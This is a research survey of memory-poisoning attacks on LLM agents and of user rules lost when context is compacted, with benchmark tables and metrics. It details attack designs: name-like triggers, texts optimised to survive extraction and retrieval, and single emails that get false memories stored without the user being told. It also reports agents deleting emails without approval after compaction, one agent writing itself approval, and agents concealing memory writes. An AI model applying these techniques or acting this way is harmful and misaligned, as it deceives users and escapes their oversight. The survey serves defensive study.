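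Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to two design choices in Hermes. Its retention policy leads it to save more, and its memory compacts at 2,200 characters, a threshold that hostile text reaches easily. The results make this explanation plausible, because the two agents differ most on false facts, false precedents and compaction, where the model chooses what to keep, and much less on commands. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, since the agents also have different prompts and tools, and nobody changed only the retention policy of one agent.

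Both agents also ran on a single model, GPT-OSS-120B. Wang and colleagues instead kept Hermes fixed and changed the model. Their attacker used the chat window to present a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. Hermes stored it in every attempt with four of the seven models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-max, in 83% of attempts with GPT-5.4, and in 20% with Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are for a different attack, but the choice of model evidently matters at least as much as the choice between OpenClaw and Hermes, and the 66.67% for Hermes depends on the model it ran on.

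It also matters which model decides what to store. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions and a separate memory system decided what to store, the hostile content reached the store in 92% of attempts and affected 88% of the answers meant to use it. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training helps more when a model decides what to store than when it answers from what is already stored. The two tests used different memory systems and different false content, so this conclusion is still a hypothesis worth testing.

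MPBench simplifies how the hostile text arrives. For email, Slack and web browsing, the tester puts the text in a labelled block beside the user's request and tells the agent that the block is untrusted. In real use, the text would come back from a tool call, usually without a warning. The label may lower the measured rates, but the agent always receives the hostile text, which raises them, as in most injection tests.

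In each case, a follow-up session tests whether the stored entry changes what the agent does. On average, 17.40% of the entries OpenClaw had written changed its behavior, compared with 64.70% for Hermes. Multiplying the success rates of the two stages can change how attacks rank. OpenClaw stored conditional commands far more often than immediate ones, but those entries rarely had an effect later, so conditional commands succeeded over both stages in about 9% of attempts, compared with about 8% for immediate commands.

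### How injection detectors fare

Prompt-injection detectors miss many attempts to poison an agent's memory, even though these usually enter through the same mail or documents as prompt injections. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors on MPBench. The best was PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model to check the input. It caught 84.44% of strong-signal attacks but only 42.50% of weak-signal ones, and flagged 1% of benign texts. PIGuard, a much smaller classifier, caught 51.67% of strong-signal attacks and 18.34% of weak-signal ones. In this role, DataFilter flagged a larger share of the benign texts (53.33%) than of the attacks (23%).

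PromptArmor detected 67.67% of attacks overall, on a test set with about three strong-signal attacks for every two weak-signal ones. An attacker who knows that the firm uses PromptArmor would write only plausible statements, which are weak-signal attacks, and the detection rate would then be 42.50%.

Dash and colleagues also retrained PIGuard on memory poisoning data. It then caught 46.66% of weak-signal attacks, far more than before, but it caught slightly fewer strong-signal attacks and its false alarm rate rose from 0.33% to 5.33%. An adapted version of PromptArmor did no better than the original. More training alone seems unlikely to solve the problem, because the text of a plausible false policy gives a classifier little to learn from. Dash and colleagues want harnesses to check each memory write as well as the input, using a record of where the content came from and what the agent may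 store.

### Memory that stores selectively

Selective storage might be a defence, judging by the low rates for AgentPoison and MINJA on Mem0. Systems such as Mem0, LangMem and A-Mem use a language model to extract the important facts from a conversation, rewrite them and discard the rest. Wang and colleagues identified three ways this disrupts a trigger-based attack. The extractor may drop the trigger as noise, store it and the false claim as separate entries, or reword it so that later queries no longer match.

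The MemPoison attack, designed in response, addresses each of these. It joins the trigger and the claim in one coherent statement so that the extractor keeps them together. It makes the trigger look like a name, which a language model tends to copy exactly when rewriting a text. It also tunes the trigger on the attacker's own embedding model (which turns texts into vectors so that a search can find similar ones) to make queries containing the trigger match the planted entry and keep other queries from matching it. The tests covered a personal, a medical and a financial assistant, each with 2,000 ordinary memories and one planted entry. On the three selective systems, the trigger and the claim were stored together in 91 to 100% of attempts, and the attack succeeded on 77 to 95% of queries containing the trigger.

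A simpler baseline from the same tests is perhaps more worrying, because the selective systems stored false claims in 87 to 100% of attempts when Wang and colleagues entered them as plain statements in conversation, without any trigger. The extractors had removed odd wording, but these claims were plainly worded and looked useful. The plain claims had no effect on queries containing the trigger, because the search never retrieved them. But an attacker who cares about one predictable subject may not need a trigger. A search for how the employee wants invoices sent would probably find a false preference about invoices by its topic alone.

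In the main experiments, the attacker talked directly to the agent. Wang and colleagues argue that the same content could arrive through a web page or an email. Success rates could be lower by those routes, since an agent may give more weight to what a user says.

### A single email that the agent does not mention

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) tests a harder case for the attacker, who sends one email and never learns what happens to it. The paper's benchmark, WhisperBench, uses a real mail server and puts one hostile message in an inbox of ordinary ones. An attack succeeds only if the agent stores the false memory, its visible reply does not reveal this, and the memory affects an answer in a new session. Concealment matters because a user who reads "I've saved the new payment address" can object at once.

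The researchers trained a language model to write the hostile emails by letting it practise on an imitation of a personal agent, then tested it on 56 cases it had not trained on. They tested each agent in background runs, which a timer starts, and in runs where the user asked it to check the mail. In a further test, the user also asked the agent to list what it had checked and done.

| Agent | Run | Stored | Not revealed | Acted on later | All three |
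|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | User request | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | User also asks for a list of actions | 67.9% | 7.1% | 48.2% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | Background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | User request | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
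| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | User also asks for a list of actions | 33.9% | 23.2% | 33.9% | 23.2% |

Five handwritten attacks that told the agent to save the content silently never got a memory stored with either of these models, so a test limited to such attacks would have made both agents look safe. In MPBench, OpenClaw stored only 8.33% of plausible false facts, but a language model had produced the texts by filling in templates, and no attacker had practised on an agent. The model and the cases also differ, so comparing the two rates doesn't measure how much practice helps. Still, the 8.33% rate is not an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve.

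The rates at which agents later act on false memories in WhisperBench are probably higher than for false memories in general. Zhang and colleagues inserted each of 200 candidate false memories directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and kept the 108 that produced the intended harmful behaviour. The "acted on later" column therefore covers only memories already known to work on one of the agents in the table. The storage rate is less affected, because the selection didn't depend on whether an email could get the memory written.

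Torres and colleagues report similar storage rates for an office email assistant. In one example, an email falsely states that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends mail meant for that colleague to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, about 98% of the hostile content reached memory and about 60% took effect later. They note that agents with long-term memory tend to retain every interaction. Such an agent stores hostile mail the same way it stores ordinary mail, so an attacker needs to do little more than send an email.

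Whether an agent conceals a false memory from the user depends partly on how much it says. In runs at the user's request, MiniMax-M2.5 stored 98.2% of the false memories but hid only 21.4% of the attempts from the user, because it tends to include its reasoning in its replies. More disciplined models give short answers that leave out the memory write and other intermediate steps. Users generally prefer these shorter answers, but they remove one of the few signs that something has gone wrong.

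Asking the agent what it did had a large effect on GPT-5.4 and a smaller one on Sonnet 4.6. For OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, complete success fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, mostly because the agent disclosed that it had written to memory. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases. The employee would usually find out that the assistant had saved something from the supplier's mail, but would then have to recognise the note as false and delete it.

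## How poisoned memories persist and act later

The false note that an outside mailbox belongs to the project team does nothing while it sits in the store. A later session has to retrieve it, and the model then has to act on it. An attack through memory therefore has three stages (write, retrieve and use), and it fails if any one of them fails:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{retrieve} \mid \text{write}) \times P(\text{use} \mid \text{write, retrieve})$$

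If the attack gets through the first stage 80% of the time and each of the other two 50% of the time, it succeeds in 20% of attempts.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, measured each stage of the attack separately in 486 cases from online shopping, travel and finance. The agent received hostile content in one session, then the testers discarded the conversation and made an ordinary request in a new session. On average across five models, the hostile content reached the agent's lasting state (its memory, its files or the data held by its tools) in 77.4% of cases. Later sessions loaded 86.3% of this stored content, and 64.6% of what they loaded changed the agent's behaviour. The whole attack succeeded in 41.9% of cases.

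The models failed at different stages. In the shopping cases, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the hostile content to memory 96.3% of the time but acted on only 39.6% of what it later loaded. GLM-5.1 wrote it only 37.0% of the time but acted on all of what it loaded. End to end, the attack succeeded slightly more often against GLM-5.1 (34.6%) than against Llama (28.4%), so a test that measured only writes would have wrongly ranked Llama as more vulnerable.

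### Persistence and propagation

Hostile content can come back in two ways. It persists when a later session retrieves the original entry, here the false note about the mailbox. It propagates when it comes back through other entries that the memory system has since created or rewritten.

A successful attack can propagate the false address to other memories. After the assistant copies a summary to the outside mailbox and the session ends, the memory system saves a record of this, including the addresses the summary went to. The next search for the project team may find this record as well as the poisoned note, or instead of it. Consolidation can also propagate the false address by merging it into an older, accurate note about the team.

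The distinction matters for cleanup because an employee who deletes the false note has dealt only with persistence. The record of last month's mail still lists four recipients, and it looks like evidence of how the firm does things.

### MemoryDojo and its five memory systems

In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues compare how far one piece of hostile text gets in different memory systems. MemoryDojo has 155 trajectories, each a series of sessions with one task per session. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from a single AgentDojo setting, such as banking. Another 31 mix tasks from all four settings, and the last 31 repeat the mixed series after a long history of ordinary conversation.

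In each run, the tester appends hostile text to one tool result, normally in the first session, and does not intervene again. The text is written to trigger a specific action, such as sending \$10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel. Before each session, the memory system searches its store using the user's request, and the harness puts the results into a fresh context. After the session, the system updates its store from a record of the session. This record omits the memories given to the agent, so an old entry cannot be saved again just because it appeared in the context.

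| System | What it stores | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | A note on each session, with generated tags and links to related notes | 5 notes, including linked ones |
| Graphiti | The text of each session, and a graph of people, things and the relations between them | 10 relations from the graph |
| Letta | The conversation history, an archive and a small core memory | The core memory every time, plus 5 results from each of two searches |
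| Mem0 | Facts that a model extracts from the session | Up to 20 facts |
| Memora | Extracted facts, search cues and the sessions behind them | Facts, plus the sessions linked to them |

Links can bring hostile text into the context even when a search does not return it directly. In one Memora run, the search returned twelve facts but not the session containing the hostile text. That session reached the agent because one of the harmless facts linked to it.

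MemoryDojo uses four main measures:

- Insertion success is the share of runs in which the store contains the hostile text after the first session, whether whole, reworded or in part.
- Retrieval success is the share of later sessions in which at least one retrieved item contains it.
- Behavioural reach per trajectory (BR) is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim in at least one later session.
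- Behavioural reach per later task (BRT) is the share of all later sessions in which it does so.

For run $j$ of $N$, let $T_j$ be the number of sessions and $t_j$ the session in which the hostile text arrives. Let $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent carries out the aim in session $t$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{BR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_{t>t_j} z_{j,t} \ge 1\Big], \qquad \mathrm{BRT} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_{t>t_j} z_{j,t}}{\sum_j (T_j - t_j)}$$

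If an agent makes one forged payment across two runs with ten later sessions each, BR is 50% and BRT is 5%. BR is the better guide when one payment is enough to ruin someone, while BRT is closer to the total damage when each incident is small.

Yang and colleagues first used a plain hostile text, then had a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, improve it for each memory system using results from a separate simulated environment. The table shows the results before and after this optimisation for an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna in the 93 single-setting trajectories.

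| System | Insertion | Retrieval | Reach per trajectory | Reach per later task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% → 97.85% | 89.84% → 93.37% | 45.70% → 70.97% | 21.02% → 44.01% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% → 100% | 33.43% → 30.61% | 24.73% → 30.11% | 7.76% → 9.31% |
| Letta | 98.92% → 95.70% | 64.88% → 72.21% | 16.67% → 50.54% | 15.30% → 46.26% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% → 77.42% | 56.70% → 71.65% | 14.52% → 39.78% | 7.90% → 21.02% |
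| Memora | 97.85% → 98.92% | 86.18% → 92.81% | 38.71% → 66.67% | 20.38% → 29.76% |

Four of the five systems stored the plain text almost every time, so insertion success is of little use for judging which of them is safer. Mem0 stored it less often, probably because its extraction step drops some of its input.

**Graphiti** kept nearly everything but retrieved the hostile text in only about a third of later sessions, because it stores the text of each session while a search returns relations from the graph. In a banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the stored session contained the hostile text word for word, but the relations that the search returned left it out. A relation is a short statement such as "Ana works on the delivery project", and an instruction about future payments probably doesn't fit that form well. This protection is a side effect of the design and would disappear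 if someone changed the search to return the stored sessions too.

In Letta, optimisation increased reach per later task almost entirely because the agent acted more often on what it retrieved. Reach is the retrieval rate multiplied by the share of sessions with a retrieval in which the agent acts. It rose from 15.3% (64.88% × 23.59%) before optimisation to 46.3% (72.21% × 64.06%) afterwards. With the new retrieval rate and the old rate of action, it would have been only 17.0%.

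The likely reason is Letta's core memory, which goes into every context ahead of the search results. In one run with optimised text, the hostile instruction entered the core memory after the first session and was still at the top of the retrieved memories before session 20. Text in that position may well look like a standing instruction. The attack also tended either to affect most of the later sessions in a run or to have no effect. Letta's two measures of reach are close together, which means that in the affected runs the agent carried out the attacker's aim in most of the later sessions. The attack also lowered the Letta agent's completion rate for legitimate tasks from 69% to 54%.

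The optimised text succeeded less often than the plain text in the session where the agent first read it but had greater reach in later tasks, so a team that improved its attacks using only first-session results would have rejected it. With Mem0, first-session success fell from 20.97% of runs to 9.68%, while reach per later task more than doubled. With Graphiti, first-session success fell from 23.12% to 4.30%, while later reach rose a little.

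Optimising the text also increased propagation. Averaged over the five systems, 28% of the sessions that retrieved the plain text involved entries other than the original, compared with 50% of those that retrieved the optimised text. Yang and colleagues suggest that an instruction looks established when several entries agree. The figures fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because an agent that carries out the aim more often also leaves more records of doing so.

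All these rates also depend on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the hostile text in every later session, but the agent acted on it in only 15.09% of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti's reach per later task was 0.28%, compared with 48.66% for Memora. Yang and colleagues optimised the texts against GPT-5.6-Luna, so texts optimised against these other models might work better on them.

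### Sleeper memories and related tasks

A false memory is far more likely to affect an assistant's behavior when the later task is related to it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Hidden in Memory*, a study of what they call sleeper memory poisoning. In their attack, a document or web page leads an assistant to save a false memory about its user, which stays unused until it becomes relevant in a later conversation. The attacker uses the same text pattern across many documents and false memories, and never has access to the memory store or the later conversation.

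The dataset contains 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change what the assistant says, for instance by inventing a preference for a brand. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent does with its tools. The later sessions used 400 of these memories, half with a related task and half with an unrelated one.

When a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, it picked the agent-action memories in 94 to 98% of related tasks and 13 to 18% of unrelated ones. Once such a memory was in context, the agents acted on it in 60 to 89% of related tasks, depending on the model, and 6 to 17% of unrelated ones. Pulipaka and colleagues explain this as assimilation, in which a false preference that bears on the task looks like the useful background a memory is supposed to supply, and the agent can follow it while also doing what the user asked.

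The study's most prominent figure, 60 to 89%, is easy to misread. The abstract of *Hidden in Memory* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML describes it as the share of successful injections. The full paper calculates it only for related tasks and for memories that are already in the context. The two descriptions give similar numbers because the retrieval rate for those tasks is above 90%, but neither includes the attempts that never reached the store, which the end-to-end rates do include. The next table covers 100 related agent tasks for each model.

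| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Used, if retrieved | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never saved the false memory, but in the only three cases where it did, it went on to act on it. In the larger test, where the memory was in the context from the start, it acted on it 60% of the time. Its protection comes almost entirely from not saving false memories, so it would be much less safe using a memory store that another model had filled.

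GPT-5.4 saved memories aimed at leaking data less often than memories aimed at sabotaging the user's work (26.1% against 37.6%, averaged over several attacks and defences). But it later acted on the data-leaking memories more often (53.3% against 46.0%). One plausible reason is that a request in a document to save an upload address looks suspicious, while uploading a file to a remembered address looks like routine work.

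Some search methods can retrieve poisoned memories even when the task is unrelated to them. Embedding search, a common method, returns the $k$ memories closest to the request, however distant they are. With $k = 5$ and a store of 40 to 60 memories, it returned the agent-action memories in 98 to 99% of the unrelated tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to similar wording, since requests to agents and false operating rules both refer to files, servers and uploads. The model that chose memories by relevance left out most of the agent-action memories.

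When an agent didn't act on a false memory, it usually ignored the memory without telling the user. GPT-5.4, for example, did this in 94 cases and openly refused in 6. In the silent cases, the user gets a correct answer but no warning, and the entry is still in the store when a related task comes up.

### Finished work with a false value in it

An agent that acts on a poisoned memory may give no sign that anything is wrong. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the example of an expense report whose reimbursement should go to a travel agency. In an earlier session, the agent read an imported note with an instruction to name a different company in all future summaries, and saved the instruction as a rule. By the time the user asks for a summary, the note is gone, but the agent still writes a complete, well-formed summary with the wrong recipient.

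One study ran 288 cases three times each on OpenClaw and Claude Code, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the models. When the agent had saved a rule from outside content, it followed that rule in a later session in 59 to 76% of cases. In 55.71% of cases, the agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and showed no odd behaviour such as looping or contradicting itself, so a monitor that checks only for failed tasks or erratic runs would have missed them.

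Rules that corrupted code, data or settings took effect in about 85% of cases, and the agents nearly always behaved normally otherwise. Rules that disrupted operations or wasted resources were harder to hide. They took effect in only 35% of cases, and the agents behaved oddly in 31% of the cases.

These rates apply only once a rule is in memory, and the test encouraged the agent to save it. The first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and an agent that hadn't saved the rule got a second prompt. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents use a saved rule than of how often they would save such a rule unprompted, for which it is poor evidence. Both models are also more than a year old.

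### One text for all three stages

The attacker's text has to meet different requirements at each of the three stages. It has to state its claim so that a summary will keep it, and it has to resemble the user's future requests so that it is retrieved later. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how these requirements conflict in four earlier attacks on four memory systems, in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*. Tuning the texts for retrieval cut the write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%, because the added wording crowded out the claim. The memory systems then removed some of that wording when they rewrote the texts. A search found 93.1% of the texts when the testers placed them in the store unchanged, but only 77.9% after the systems had processed them.

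The paper's own attack, PipePoison, tunes a text against all three stages together on copies of agent systems that the attacker runs locally, without feedback from the victim. The tests covered 300 tasks and twelve combinations of agent framework and memory system. Each memory store already held 1,000 ordinary memories, including the correct answers to the tasks. When the attacker's copy matched the victim's system, the claim reached memory in 76.1% of cases and changed the agent's behaviour in 73.4%. The best earlier attack reached 54.3%, and agents with no poisoned memory did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of cases. Because PipePoison changed behaviour almost as often as its claim reached memory, nearly all of its failures must have happened when the claim was being written to memory.

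An attacker who publishes a text on the web doesn't know which agents will read it. The same texts still succeeded in 58 to 64% of cases when both the agent software and the underlying models differed from the copies used to tune the texts. Heavier tuning raised success to 91% against a matching system but lowered it to between 46 and 58% against different systems, because the texts became specialised to the copies. A red team that tunes its attack on the system under test therefore measures the risk from an attacker who knows that system, which is higher than the risk from a text left on a public page.

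The attack's success also depended on how much other material the tool returned. It succeeded in 71 to 76% of cases when the hostile text was the only item, and in 47 to 52% when there were ten items. Many tests show the agent a single hostile document, so they resemble the one-item case more than an ordinary search of a full mailbox would.

### Whether an empty memory overstates the risk

The MemoryDojo results above come from agents whose memory was empty at the start, so the hostile text was one of the first entries and competed with few others. To see how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues reran the 31 mixed trajectories after loading each memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, roughly 500 messages. The table compares the results without and with this history.

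| System | Retrieval | Reach per trajectory | Reach per later task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% → 37.98% | 46.77% → 31.45% | 8.24% → 4.66% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% → 5.32% | 25.00% → 12.90% | 2.73% → 1.54% |
| Letta | 55.66% → 7.94% | 37.90% → 0% | 14.29% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% → 19.38% | 32.26% → 21.77% | 6.43% → 2.58% |
| Memora | 74.42% → 44.18% | 60.48% → 45.16% | 8.44% → 5.32% |

The systems stored the hostile text about as often as before, but retrieval fell in all five. Letta changed most, going from the highest reach per later task without the history to none with it. Yang and colleagues think existing memories may affect what Letta promotes to its core memory. If so, the hostile text would no longer have reached core memory, which had made it so effective. A further test on the single-setting trajectories is consistent with this explanation. Letta's reach per later task was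 6.65% when the text arrived halfway through a trajectory, compared with 46.26% when it arrived at the start. Mem0 showed no such drop (25.00% against 21.02%).

With Memora, the history reduced the number of incidents more than the number of users affected. The testers tried four attack aims on each of the 31 trajectories, giving 124 runs per system. The published rates imply that the Memora agent carried out the aim at least once in 56 of these runs (45%), and about two and a half times on average in each affected run. That is still a worrying rate if the aim is a payment to a thief's account, because even one payment does harm.

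Other studies also find that a fuller store hinders the retrieval of poisoned memories more than their writing. *Hidden in Memory* reports that existing memories made little difference to whether most assistants saved a false one. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested an attack through ordinary queries against a store with only six correct entries. When the agent retrieved three memories at a time, Llama-3.1-8B stored the hostile records in 99% of attempts, but the attack never succeeded. When it retrieved ten, the attack succeeded in 27% of attempts. For GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 6% to 38%. The paper argues that real medical systems, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack.

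That argument holds for attacks that rely on chance similarity, but a text written to be retrieved loses much less of its effect in a large store. Zang and colleagues enlarged the victim's store from 100 to 3,000 memories, and PipePoison still succeeded in 59 to 69% of cases. The trigger-based attack by Wang and colleagues reached its high success rates in stores of 2,000 memories. Even in a large store, a false note about where to send invoices would compete with few others for retrieval if most notes were about other subjects.

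The subject of the other memories may therefore matter more than their number. Zang and colleagues tested a search that favours recent entries and let 100 further sessions pass. The attack then succeeded in 57 to 66% of cases when the new memories were on other subjects, and in 49 to 59% when they were on the same subject. MemoryDojo's history is general conversation, such as requests for documentaries, while an office assistant would have real notes about the team and its invoices. Those notes might push a false one out of the search results, or contradict it when the search returns both.

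Testing with an empty memory overstates the risk for most systems, and greatly overstates it for Letta. It also ranks the systems in the wrong order. By reach per later task, Letta was the worst of the five systems when tested empty and the best after 50 sessions. But a new user's assistant does start empty, so the empty-memory result describes the first weeks of use. Testing both conditions takes little extra work once the trajectories exist, and testing with a store of notes from the agent's actual work would be better than either.

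## Rules lost when the context is summarised

Unlike a poisoned memory, which adds something false to the agent's context, compaction can do harm by removing a rule that the user gave and still expects the agent to follow. This can happen without an attacker, and the agent's work may look normal afterwards.

So far the office assistant's rule against outside mail has stayed in the context because the harness rereads it from a file. Suppose instead that the employee typed the rule into the conversation at nine in the morning. At ten the employee asks the assistant to send the delivery dates to everyone involved. The assistant writes to the three colleagues and says it left out the supplier's contact because of the rule. By four it has read so much that the harness compacts the context. The summary contains the dates, the open questions and the next steps, but not the rule. When the employee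 asks for an updated version to go to everyone involved, the assistant also sends it to the supplier's contact, with the team's remarks on price included.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives a similar example. An assistant refuses to email a contract to an outside lawyer. A few thousand tokens later, after one compaction, the same model gets the same request and sends the contract.

### Why summaries drop rules

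Summaries drop rules mainly because harnesses prompt the model for other information. Anthropic's default compaction prompt is for a summary that lets the model carry on with the task, including its current state, next steps and anything it has learned. The rule about outside mail is none of these. It is what *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a side constraint. Part of the paper's definition is that removing such a constraint leaves the main goal intact and changes only which ways of pursuing it are acceptable. The assistant would have to search again for any delivery dates the summary omitted, but nothing in the remaining text would show that the rule was missing.

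Summaries are also short. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, contexts of about 100,000 tokens were reduced to roughly 350 to 860 tokens. The supplier's name occurs in dozens of messages and the rule in only one, so a summary is more likely to leave out the rule. A harness that drops the oldest messages instead can do even worse, since users tend to state their rules at the start.

A summary can also keep a rule but change it so that it no longer works. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, separates outright loss from weakening and misbinding. "No mail leaves the company" might be weakened to "the user prefers internal mail", which permits external mail. Misbinding might turn it into "do not send the contract outside", which is just as strict but covers the contract instead of all mail. A test that only searched the summary for the word "outside" would wrongly count this second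 version as intact.

### An inbox that was too large

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. The agent began deleting emails. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Yue had to run to the computer to stop it, and that the same workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox. In a post reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison, Yue explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the original instruction.

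Wang and colleagues based an experiment on this incident. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it using OpenClaw's compaction prompt. A scripted user then sent a message such as "Continue", but never approved a deletion. They ran the agent up to compaction 20 times and continued each run once with each of five phrases, for a total of 100 sessions.

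None of the 100 sessions had a deletion before compaction, and 30 had at least one afterwards. In a repeat from the same summaries, the scripted user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, and 13 of 100 sessions still had a deletion.

The summary kept the rule in 25 sessions and lost it in 75. Deletions occurred in 2 of the sessions where the rule was kept and 28 of those where it was lost.

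| Sessions after compaction | Number | With an unapproved deletion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary lost the rule | 75 | 28 | 37% |
| Summary kept the rule | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| User restated the rule | 100 | 13 | 13% |

This comparison is better evidence than the rise from 0 to 30 that losing the rule matters, because all the sessions in it had gone through compaction. But the effective sample sizes are smaller than the counts suggest. Five sessions share each summary, so the 25 that kept the rule come from only five summaries, and the 0 of 100 before compaction comes from 20 distinct runs.

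Thirteen failures occurred even after the rule was restated, so the missing sentence was only part of the problem. In one session, the agent wrote itself a statement that resembled approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation but called the deletion tool in the same step, and went on to delete eight emails. The summaries may have contributed. One summary printed by Wang and colleagues had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam, and restating the rule doesn't correct that change.

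### How many rules survive

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues built ConPACT, an evaluation suite with 15 side constraints. Some limit actions ("draft emails but let me send them"), and others concern information, working methods, preferences or the form of the answer. They inserted each constraint into 150 long histories, 50 of each of three kinds, then compacted each history and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the summary still stated the constraint. A human checked 50 of these verdicts and agreed with all of them.

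On average, the compaction methods retained 17% of the constraints. The table gives retention for five of the eight configurations.

| Compaction method | Chat | Tool use | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 1.3% | 18.5% | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 0% | 36.3% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 28.3% | 53.7% | 26.0% |
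| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 6.7% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

The 17% is an unweighted average over all eight configurations and three kinds of history, and it is a poor guide to any particular agent. The two configurations with GPT-5.4-mini average about 50%, even though their histories were more than twice as long as the others', and the other six average about 6%. A stronger model might well do better still.

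OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, which helped a good deal in tool use and research, but in chat the prompt did worse than Anthropic's. The chat histories join more than a hundred conversations on related subjects, so a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as no longer in force. An explicit request to preserve every lasting constraint raised retention in chat from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 3.3% to 37.6% for the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B.

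Retention also depended on the length of the history and the position of the rule. In the tool-use histories, it reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of the rules from the first user message, 57% of those from the middle and 80% of those from the last message. Halving the history raised retention to 59% for rules in the first message and left it almost unchanged for those in the last. Wang and colleagues infer that retention depends on the distance between the rule and the compaction prompt, which comes at the end of the history.

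Users can make a rule a little more likely to survive summarisation by changing how they phrase it. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of plainly worded rules in the tool-use histories. It kept 18.5% when the user said that the rule applied for the rest of the session, 22.0% when the user called it important, and 24.1% when the user did both. Repeating a rule up to about ten times also helped, but going beyond thirty added little.

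A missing rule does no harm if the agent would have behaved well anyway, so ConPACT also tests behaviour. In one version, the agent could answer freely or call tools, and a judge checked what it did against six of the constraints. The agent complied in 73.4% of cases with the full history in context. After compaction it complied in 31.8%, little more than the 27.8% when nobody had stated the rule. When the testers appended the rule after the summary, compliance was 99.7%, so the agent was able to follow it. Even without compaction, the long history lowered compliance from 99.7% to 73.4%.

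### Comparing with an agent that never had the rule

Chen's benchmark, ConstraintRot, focuses on forbidden actions. Each scenario states a rule, continues with ordinary work and ends with a request that would break the rule if carried out in the obvious way. A program then checks the agent's tool call for violations, such as a recipient outside the permitted domain. Chen ran nine tasks three times each on seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. These are the violation rates in three of the conditions.

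| Model | No rule given | Rule in full context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The no-rule condition shows how often a model takes the forbidden action when nobody has forbidden it. In more than half of those episodes the models didn't take it anyway, so even a compactor that erased every rule might produce violations in only about 47% of cases. Let $v_{\text{none}}$, $v_{\text{full}}$ and $v_{\text{comp}}$ be the violation rates with no rule, with the rule in full context and after compaction. The share of the rule's effect that compaction removes is

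$$L = \frac{v_{\text{comp}} - v_{\text{full}}}{v_{\text{none}} - v_{\text{full}}} = \frac{30 - 0}{47 - 0} \approx 64\%$$

The same calculation for ConPACT's test with free answers gives about 91%. The inbox experiment had no condition without the rule, so we can't tell what share of the rule's effect the 30 deletions represent.

DeepSeek and Kimi committed violations more often after compaction than when they were given no rule. Chen suggests that a summary which presents the forbidden step as pending work makes that step seem normal. This explanation would fit the rewritten task in the inbox experiment, but each cell has only 27 episodes, and DeepSeek committed 16 violations after compaction against 10 with no rule.

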